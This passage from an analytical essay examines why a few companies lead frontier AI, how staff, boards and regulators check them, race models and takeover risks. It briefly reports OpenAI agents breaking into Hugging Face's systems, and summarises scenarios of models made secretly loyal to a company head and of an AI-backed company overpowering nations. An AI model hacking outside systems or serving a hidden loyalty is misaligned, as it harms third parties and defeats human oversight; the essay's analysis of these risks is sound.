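| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 1.05 trillion | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 36 |

Mistral is not ahead of these Chinese companies, even though it has stronger links to the incumbents and can buy Nvidia's best chips freely. Model size doesn't fully determine performance even within one company, since DeepSeek's smaller model beat its larger one.

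DeepSeek and Moonshot show that developers without early hires can get within months of the frontier. Neither has reached it, and both have been able to learn from models that others built first. Their progress is better evidence against lock-in from early hiring than against the importance of compute, because a shortage of chips may be what keeps them behind.

### How much can 12 cases prove?

A random draw of three frontier developers from the 12 would include one incumbent on average, which matches the actual number. Three incumbents would have been hard to attribute to chance, since fewer than 2% of draws give that result. But about 24% of draws include at least two, so even two incumbents could plausibly have arisen by chance. The early hiring could therefore have given companies a moderate advantage that a table of this size would not reveal.

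The choice of companies also matters, because the table leaves out the thousands of firms that never tried to build a frontier model. One leader out of four incumbents is an excellent record compared with theirs.

Talent and compute are also hard to separate because each attracts the other. Hinton went to Google for its computers, and investors gave Discovery Loop $1.2 billion largely because of who had founded it. The capital that OpenAI and Anthropic have now is mostly a result of their success. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, slightly less than OpenAI collected in its years as a non-profit. At that time, Anthropic would have ranked high on talent and low on compute, and it would have looked like a poor bet next to Meta. Its later success favours the people claim, although it had to obtain the compute before it could reach the frontier.

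Management and timing seem to explain much of the remaining difference. OpenAI put its best people and most of its computers into one large language model while Google was dividing its effort between two laboratories. But people readily blame management after a company fails, and they might have praised the same habits if it had succeeded. Google's merger of the two laboratories is the closest available test, because the company had much the same researchers just before and after it. The merged laboratory went from being caught off guard to roughly level with its rivals in two and a half years. Google was also spending far more on compute by then, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better management from that of more chips.

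## Did scarce researchers win lasting checks on their employers?

Researchers whom every company wants to hire can ask for more than money. DeepMind's founders made Google promise how it would use their work, and OpenAI's staff overruled their own board by threatening to resign. An employer can easily keep such a promise at first, but the promise is useful only if someone can enforce it later, when it has become hard to keep.

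### DeepMind's conditions of sale

Google agreed to create an AI ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. The founders also got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes. Neither company has published the contract, but Hassabis didn't dispute the promise when an interviewer raised it years later. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in 2026, quotes the exchange in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).

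Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* gives the most detailed account of the ethics board, based mostly on anonymous sources. One said that senior London barristers had drafted an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. Another said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board. If both were right, Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind but would not fully control AGI, the most valuable product the company could build.

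But the board's main power depended on an invention that didn't exist, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the board was doing anything in the meantime. The Guardian repeatedly asked who was on the board and got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016, when Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board".

Hassabis also had informal power. Many of DeepMind's staff were more loyal to him than to Google, and Google would rather employ them through him than lose them to Facebook or Apple. But Alphabet had leverage over the founders too. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had made them wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale.

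Google's takeover of DeepMind Health in November 2018 showed that the founders' agreement gave outsiders little protection. DeepMind Health made software for British hospitals, which got three days' notice of the change. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move without the hospital's consent and that Google couldn't use the data for other products.

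DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

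Hassabis later explained why he had stopped trying. In a passage Turner quotes from the book *The Infinity Machine*, he said a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He thought he could do more by earning Google's trust and being in the room when it made decisions. Turner replies that a person in the room faces the same pressure as a board, but with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake.

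Turner's reply is convincing from the public's perspective, because nobody outside Google can check what Hassabis prevented. Influence that comes with a job can also end when the job does, and Hassabis gave up running the lab day to day in August 2026.

### The power to leave

OpenAI's founders argued about this problem in September 2017, while negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, writing that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual".

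A new laboratory has little of value besides its researchers. Later it has trained models, software, computers and hundreds of other employees, so it can carry on when a founder resigns. If Sutskever and Brockman were right, a researcher's threat to leave becomes weaker just as the decisions become more important. They therefore wanted a structure in which nobody could become a dictator, whatever his intentions.

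Musk answered within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". He evidently saw their ability to leave as a serious threat, at least in 2017.

They kept a formal structure, a non-profit whose board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors, including Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned.

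Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. By 22 November Altman was returning as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

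The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology. If nine in ten employees had moved there, the board would have kept a non-profit with good models and hardly anyone to improve them. Altman would have been building the next models at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could dismiss him. Upholding the dismissal would therefore have defeated its purpose.

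Many employees probably trusted Altman more than directors who wouldn't explain themselves. They also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Los Angeles Times reported that two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified in 2026 that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness. If they had said so in detail at the time, the staff might have responded differently.

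So Sutskever and Brockman were right about individuals, since OpenAI went on setting records after Sutskever left in May 2024. But almost the whole staff could still threaten to leave together for a company with enough compute. That threat was stronger than anything the board could do, and the staff used it to remove a limit on their chief executive.

Something similar had happened on a smaller scale at Google. In 2019 the company set up an outside council to advise on AI ethics, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of its members. Google cancelled the council after little more than a week (Piper 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*).

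### What state officials obtained from OpenAI

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the plan. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

The two states attached conditions to the final version that October. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. On safety questions, the operating company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The former employees supplied arguments, but the attorneys general's power to go to court probably made more difference.

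These conditions have weaknesses too. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. If the directors dismiss Altman again, they could face a revolt like the one in 2023.

### Anthropic's trust and the pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders themselves came up with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trustees hold a special class of stock whose power to elect directors grew in stages. They have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. These arrangements protect them from investors who want higher profits.

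The trustees can't veto a model or a contract, though. They have to act through directors, who depend largely on managers for information. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without its consent. The trust might have the same problem as OpenAI's board, because Anthropic's staff could leave with a dismissed chief executive and several rich companies would gladly hire them. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn 2026), one DeepMind employee described Anthropic's staff as "Dario-pilled". That is a rival's opinion, but if it's accurate, a mass departure would be quite likely.

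In February 2026 Anthropic weakened one of its best-known promises, the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The previous policy required the board to consult the trust about changes, but the trust could not veto them.

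Anthropic reasonably argues that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue. But leads at the frontier are so short that a developer will seldom have one it considers significant, which means the exception will probably apply most of the time.

Days later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Its existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic kept those limits even though the Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and then did so. Within a week, Anthropic's leaders had chosen to drop one commitment and keep another, and the trust isn't known to have decided either question.

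### Google's staff and the Pentagon

Google had faced a similar choice in 2018 over Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Those principles were also part of why it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract.

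The ban lasted nearly seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025 in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. He later said that the world had become more dangerous and that the principles hadn't changed, because Google would still require the benefits to substantially outweigh the harms. Employees can't know in advance what work a weighing of benefits and harms will rule out, as they could with a rule against weapons.

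Turner tried to stop the next Pentagon deal from inside Google. He reasoned that the company could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few people it couldn't easily replace, and that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. He also thought a large coalition would be easier to break up, since Google could offer some of its senior members big bonuses to stay. About 250 employees signed his petition asking Dean to oppose any deal without limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

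Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the brief and the memory of 2018 made some Pentagon officials reluctant to rely on Google. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff assess it, but Turner never received their assessment.

In late April, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified work. Google signed a contract for it anyway, within days. The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* explains that Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions. It's therefore hard to see how Google could enforce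 those terms.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks such a threat would have produced at least one binding term. This is a guess about private conversations. Turner may also have overestimated Dean's leverage, since Google's models recovered within months of Dean's departure in August.

Google's competitors made the protest harder to win. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted comparable terms. The government had also just shown that it would punish a company that refused. Google had faced neither risk when it gave up Project Maven.

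### A union and the right to criticise

On 5 May 2026 DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions. They wanted an end to Google's AI work for the US and Israeli militaries, the return of the 2018 ban, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. In an earlier vote, 98% of the staff who belonged to one of the unions had supported the bid, but Mint doesn't give the number of voters.

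Google declined two weeks later and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks failed. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 people.

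A victory might not give employees what they want. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management says staff could negotiate about hours and holiday pay, but not about which contracts the company takes. Management is probably right about the legal minimum, since British law obliges an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays when a union wins recognition this way. The union would therefore have to persuade Google to discuss military work, or pressure it into doing so.

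Staff have had more success in winning freedom to speak. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer, resigned over military contracts in October (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). She then publicised a clause in her contract that banned her from criticising Google for life. Google says new employees' contracts no longer include the part of the ban that applies after they leave (Spider's Web, *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania*, 2026). Staff also wanted Google to delete the old clauses, not just leave them unenforced, and by December the company was looking into it.

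This concession is modest, but it may last longer than the weapons ban did. Google could withdraw a published principle on its own, but it usually needs the employee's agreement to put a clause back into a signed contract.

### The July 2026 letter

Employees of rival companies have also started to act together. In March 2026 almost 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In July more than 1,200 at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown in AI development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. The July letter addressed the problem that rivals can carry on when employees protest at only one company.

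Two months later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

The employees may have influenced Amodei, as the similar titles suggest, but other events in those months could explain his essay equally well. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September, each time after discovering that its agents had done things they shouldn't have. Neither the letter nor the essay produced a collective slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released stronger models that autumn.

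### Checks from outside

The table compares the main outside checks on American developers in late 2026 by what they require and who could remove them.

| Check | What it requires | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outsiders work inside the company | The company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Any company can stop complying, since the accord isn't legally enforceable |
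| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans, report serious incidents and not punish safety staff who report dangers | Legislators or courts |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar plans and incident reports | Legislators or courts |
| State conditions on OpenAI | The non-profit keeps control and can stop a release | OpenAI, but only with the states' agreement or a court's |

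Embedded evaluators would get closer to the work than any regulator. When OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR published details of how hundreds of agents had coordinated. But an evaluator working inside a company at its invitation has some of the same weaknesses as DeepMind's ethics board. The company could limit access or end the arrangement if the findings became inconvenient, though an evaluator who could publish without permission would be much harder to ignore.

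The state laws should last longer, but they don't impose large penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged that much every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The laws also mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, so a company could follow them and still release a dangerous model.

Outside checks work better when employees can talk. An auditor may not know which experiment to ask about, and a regulator usually learns of a problem after the employees who saw it firsthand. Liguori told Steinhorn that regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak. California's protection for safety staff is therefore one of the more useful parts of its law, although it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks.

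### When compute matters more and AI does more of the research

A team's threat to stop work is worth about *w* × *c*, where *w* is the number of weeks its employer would need to replace it and *c* is the employer's loss per week. More compute makes *c* larger, because expensive chips do less useful work when nobody can direct the experiments. Anthropic spent at least $230 million a week on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If half of that were wasted during a four-week stoppage, the loss would be $460 million.

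Automation reduces *w*. Anthropic says its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, however, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. If *c* tripled while *w* fell from twelve weeks to three, the threat would lose a quarter of its value. If AI systems could take over the work immediately, the threat would be worth almost nothing, however much the chips cost.

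Staff power could rise before it falls. While AI systems still need supervision, the few people who can supervise them may be even harder to replace than today's researchers. A small group can agree on a demand more easily than 700 people, but it would cost their employer less to pay them off.

DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers. Liguori thinks the companies couldn't withstand strikes, because systems like Gemini need constant maintenance. Her colleagues have threatened to withhold research but haven't yet done so on a large scale. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

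The cost of compute also limits where researchers can go, because a team needs a very rich backer to train a frontier model. Researchers can still threaten to leave one rich company for another, but that helps them only when the other company has a better policy. In April 2026, most of Google's rivals were willing to accept similar Pentagon terms.

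## Would control by more developers be safer?

OpenAI's founders believed that AI would be safer if Google wasn't the only company able to build it, and at first they also meant to share their research with everyone. Open publication could add more developers to the frontier than one new laboratory would, because it helps anyone with enough computers build powerful AI. Hassabis objected to open publication within weeks of OpenAI's launch.

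### The dispute over openness

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis told Musk in an email that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" and that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). For the details he referred Musk to *Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The essay opens with H. G. Wells, who in 1914 imagined atomic bombs that a man could carry in a handbag. Publishing the design of such a bomb would prevent a monopoly, but it would hardly make anyone safer.

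Sutskever gave Musk a summary of Alexander's argument. The argument assumes that AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If both are true, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI.

He didn't dispute this, but thought OpenAI could share less as AI got closer. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" within an hour of Hassabis's email.

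Hassabis ran a laboratory that OpenAI was trying to recruit from, so he wasn't impartial, but Sutskever had conceded most of his point. If a laboratory publishes while AI is weak and stops when AI becomes powerful, it spreads the technology only when doing so matters little. The laboratory decides when to stop publishing, and after that everyone else has to trust it to share the benefits.

Safety researchers were also divided. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) noted that many people feared leaving a small group to create general AI and choose its values. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) examined different forms of openness separately, which makes sense because a company can publish its safety research while keeping its weights secret.

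Today's debate is mostly about open-weight models. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can't inspect, adapt or control. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, so more of the best researchers should be able to study frontier models without joining a secretive company.

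The comparison with aviation works as long as people survive the errors and can learn from them. It is much weaker for errors that nobody can reverse, and a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander says he thinks only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, but he also notes that its developer can't stop criminals from using it for hacking or for advice on making weapons.

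### A race in which caution costs speed

Adding a developer may be dangerous even if nobody publishes anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

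Giving up 0.1 of safety therefore helps a team in the race as much as being 0.1 more capable would. Cutting corners on safety can easily decide the race if μ is small, but it seldom changes who wins if μ is large, because teams then differ so much in capability.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

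Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *se*, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the cut costs it ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

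*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. When the formula gives less than 1, doubling the number of teams halves everyone's safety.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the next best. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better for the runner-up if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. The average gap is μ/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as more teams join.

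The table applies the formulas with *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ | Risk with two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| No capabilities | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8% | 12% | 19% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one row, where each team knows only its own capability. There, the weak teams take the most risks, and with five teams a weak one seldom wins. Even this benefit is limited, since the risk would be 46% with 20 teams and the same μ and *e*.

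Frontier AI probably comes closest to the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, because developers publish test scores and customers can compare the models. Rivals can't see unreleased models, though. Leads are short, so under this theoretical model a leader has little room for caution.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and directing research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. OpenAI's founders did nearly the opposite of the first two. They added a team, partly because they feared that Hassabis might become a dictator, which suggests a high value of *e*, the enmity between teams in the paper's model.

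### Objections to the race model

In the model, one team wins permanently. In reality, the lead has often changed hands and nobody has won, so a developer that falls behind because it was careful can catch up later. A hard takeoff might make the race much more like the model.

Commenters in an online discussion, *AI arms race*, raised another objection: teams have some reason to make their AI safe, because an unsafe system may not work well. Google's hurried launch of Bard is a mild example, since Alphabet's share price fell after a single factual mistake. The objection applies best to faults that customers notice, because a model that behaves well in tests and badly years later would still win the race.

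The other objection is that the model has no regulator. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10%, whether there were two teams or 20. But the regulator would have to measure safety and enforce the minimum on every team, including those in other countries.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some simplifications, such as that teams might dislike some rivals more than others or have only a vague idea of one another's capability. They don't list the omission that matters most here, which is the abuse of power. The risk they calculate covers only accidents, so an AI that works perfectly for a would-be dictator counts as a success. This omission naturally biases the results towards fewer teams.

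### Are a few companies easier to regulate?

A regulator can inspect three developers more thoroughly than 30, and it can learn who is training large models from even fewer suppliers. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. Governments can restrict exports of processors, chip-making equipment, design software and cloud services, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, but they have no comparable way to stop an idea from spreading.

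But a government also has to want to regulate. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that when the heads of six companies signed the White House accord at a lunch in September 2026, they agreed to leave audits to their own boards, and no public authority got the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Six executives can agree on what they want from a president more easily than 60 can, so having few companies may make regulation easier to enforce but also easier for the companies to avoid.

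Dependence on a few suppliers is a weakness too. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed $105 billion for its data centres. After a crisis at Nvidia in November cost the company more than $1.3 trillion in market value, *The Jensen Huang affair is a warning against market concentration* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that one executive's mistakes shouldn't be able to stall an industry.

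The people in charge of the leading companies say they are uneasy too. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman was still worried in August 2026 about control in too few hands. He has reportedly told OpenAI's staff that AI development could end in three ways (The News International, *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*). In the ending he prefers, an international body inspects every frontier developer, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In the "Demis plan", the main laboratories merge their work into one international project. In the ending he called terrible, one developer gets far enough ahead to destroy its rivals' chips. He also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground, as the race model would predict.

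Hindustan Times' *‘History will be stunned’* reports that Bill Gates, whom Altman had once proposed for OpenAI's board, said individual companies can no longer restrain AI and governments must step in. Amodei is more wary of governments. In a CBS interview quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and suggested joint oversight by several elected governments. He has an interest in keeping his company free of any one government's control, but he is right that a regulator strong enough to control every developer would itself need checks.

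### How a small group could take power

Power is unequal today but still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could make their successors loyal to him too, without anyone else knowing. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to an AI better than any human expert at strategy, hacking or weapons design. All three scenarios require AI much more capable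 than today's, so nobody can test the argument directly.

Having several developers would reduce some of these risks. If a government buys AI for critical systems from independent suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, one model with a secret loyalty can't control all of those systems. But they also warn that competition could push armed forces to adopt autonomous systems before adequate safeguards exist.

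*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a short lead could become dangerous. The top developers are within a few months of one another, which matters little now. If AI took over AI research and progress became ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. The leading company's AI might then be so far ahead that the police and the army would have to rely on it for protection, even against the company itself.

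Cotra considers trying to keep several companies level, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and that a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe. In the race model, the gap Δ allows the leader to take precautions, but in Cotra's scenario a gap like that could make the leader too powerful for anyone to stop, so no number of developers removes both dangers.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If there were a 50% chance of both conditions being met, this scenario would contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

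Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes for company leaders add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives is that a company's own government would probably notice the company gaining power and could step in.

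These numbers are one person's judgement, based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the author gives wide ranges. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages. The reason for the ranking is plausible, but it would be less so if AI progressed too fast for a government to notice in time. The 8% understates what companies contribute, since an elected leader on the second route needs a company as a partner.

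More developers might even make it easier to find one that would agree to an improper request. If each of three developers independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only one time in eight. Real companies don't decide independently, but the Pentagon found willing suppliers after Anthropic refused its terms.

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a scenario in which elections continue but a few rich people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes, and voters go along because they are getting richer. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even without a small group in charge. It says economies and states have served people because they needed people's work, and if AI does the work better, organisations that keep humans in charge will lose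 out to those that don't. On this account, adding competitors could speed up the loss of human influence.

### Matching remedies to causes

If a few companies control AI because skilled people are scarce, governments could void non-competes, as California does, and review licensing-and-hiring deals as mergers. But if the cause is the cost of compute, these measures would mostly help researchers move between the same few rich companies.

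| Remedy | If talent is the bottleneck | If compute is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement of staff | Rivals can hire the people they need | Staff can move, but mostly between rich companies |
| Review of hiring deals | Promising teams stay independent | Independent teams still can't afford frontier training |
| Public compute | Few people can use it well | Universities and small companies get some of what they lack |
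| Rules for cloud contracts | Little effect | Developers depend less on one supplier |
| Chip policy | Little effect | Governments can make it easier or harder to join the frontier |
| Outside audits and a right of appeal | Useful | Useful |

Marciniak's paper is mainly about dependence on infrastructure. He points out that customers may be able to choose among several models that all run on the same cloud or chips. He therefore wants European competition authorities to consider computing contracts, access to models and switching costs together when they review a partnership or acquisition. He also wants public bodies that buy AI to insist on exportable records, access for independent auditors and a realistic plan for changing supplier.

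Public compute needn't add another developer to the race. Marciniak proposes public compute for universities, regulators, small companies and civil society, partly so that they can check developers' claims. A regulator that tests a frontier model makes it harder for the developer to hide a fault, and has no reason to rush out a model of its own. Subsidising a fourth or fifth company to train frontier models would spread power more, but it would also make the race closer.

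Marciniak's legal remedies protect people affected by AI systems, whoever built the systems. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so it doesn't make every business decision grounds for a rights claim. People have to rely largely on narrower laws, such as those on data protection, employment and AI. The AI Act already requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. Marciniak would extend such assessments to AI that affects access to jobs, schools, health care or benefits. He would also give anyone seriously affected by an AI-supported decision the reasons for it, the relevant evidence, an identifiable human decision-maker and a way to appeal. An employer that rejected an applicant on a model's advice couldn't then pass the blame to the developer.

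Marciniak reviewed laws and examples but did not measure how well any remedy works. A right of appeal would not help stop a coup or slow a race, but it would be equally useful whether early hiring or data centres had made the incumbents dominant.

The same is true of audits for secret loyalties and of Cotra's two proposals, which also need outside verification. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep its best AI to itself. That could put dangerous abilities on the market, including those of restricted models like GPT-6 Cyber. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders, which carries less of that risk but requires someone to choose the stakeholders.

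Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. This would be a strong safeguard against a company's leaders if auditors could verify it, but a weaker one against a head of government who can change the law, and nonplus thinks most of the danger comes from heads of government.
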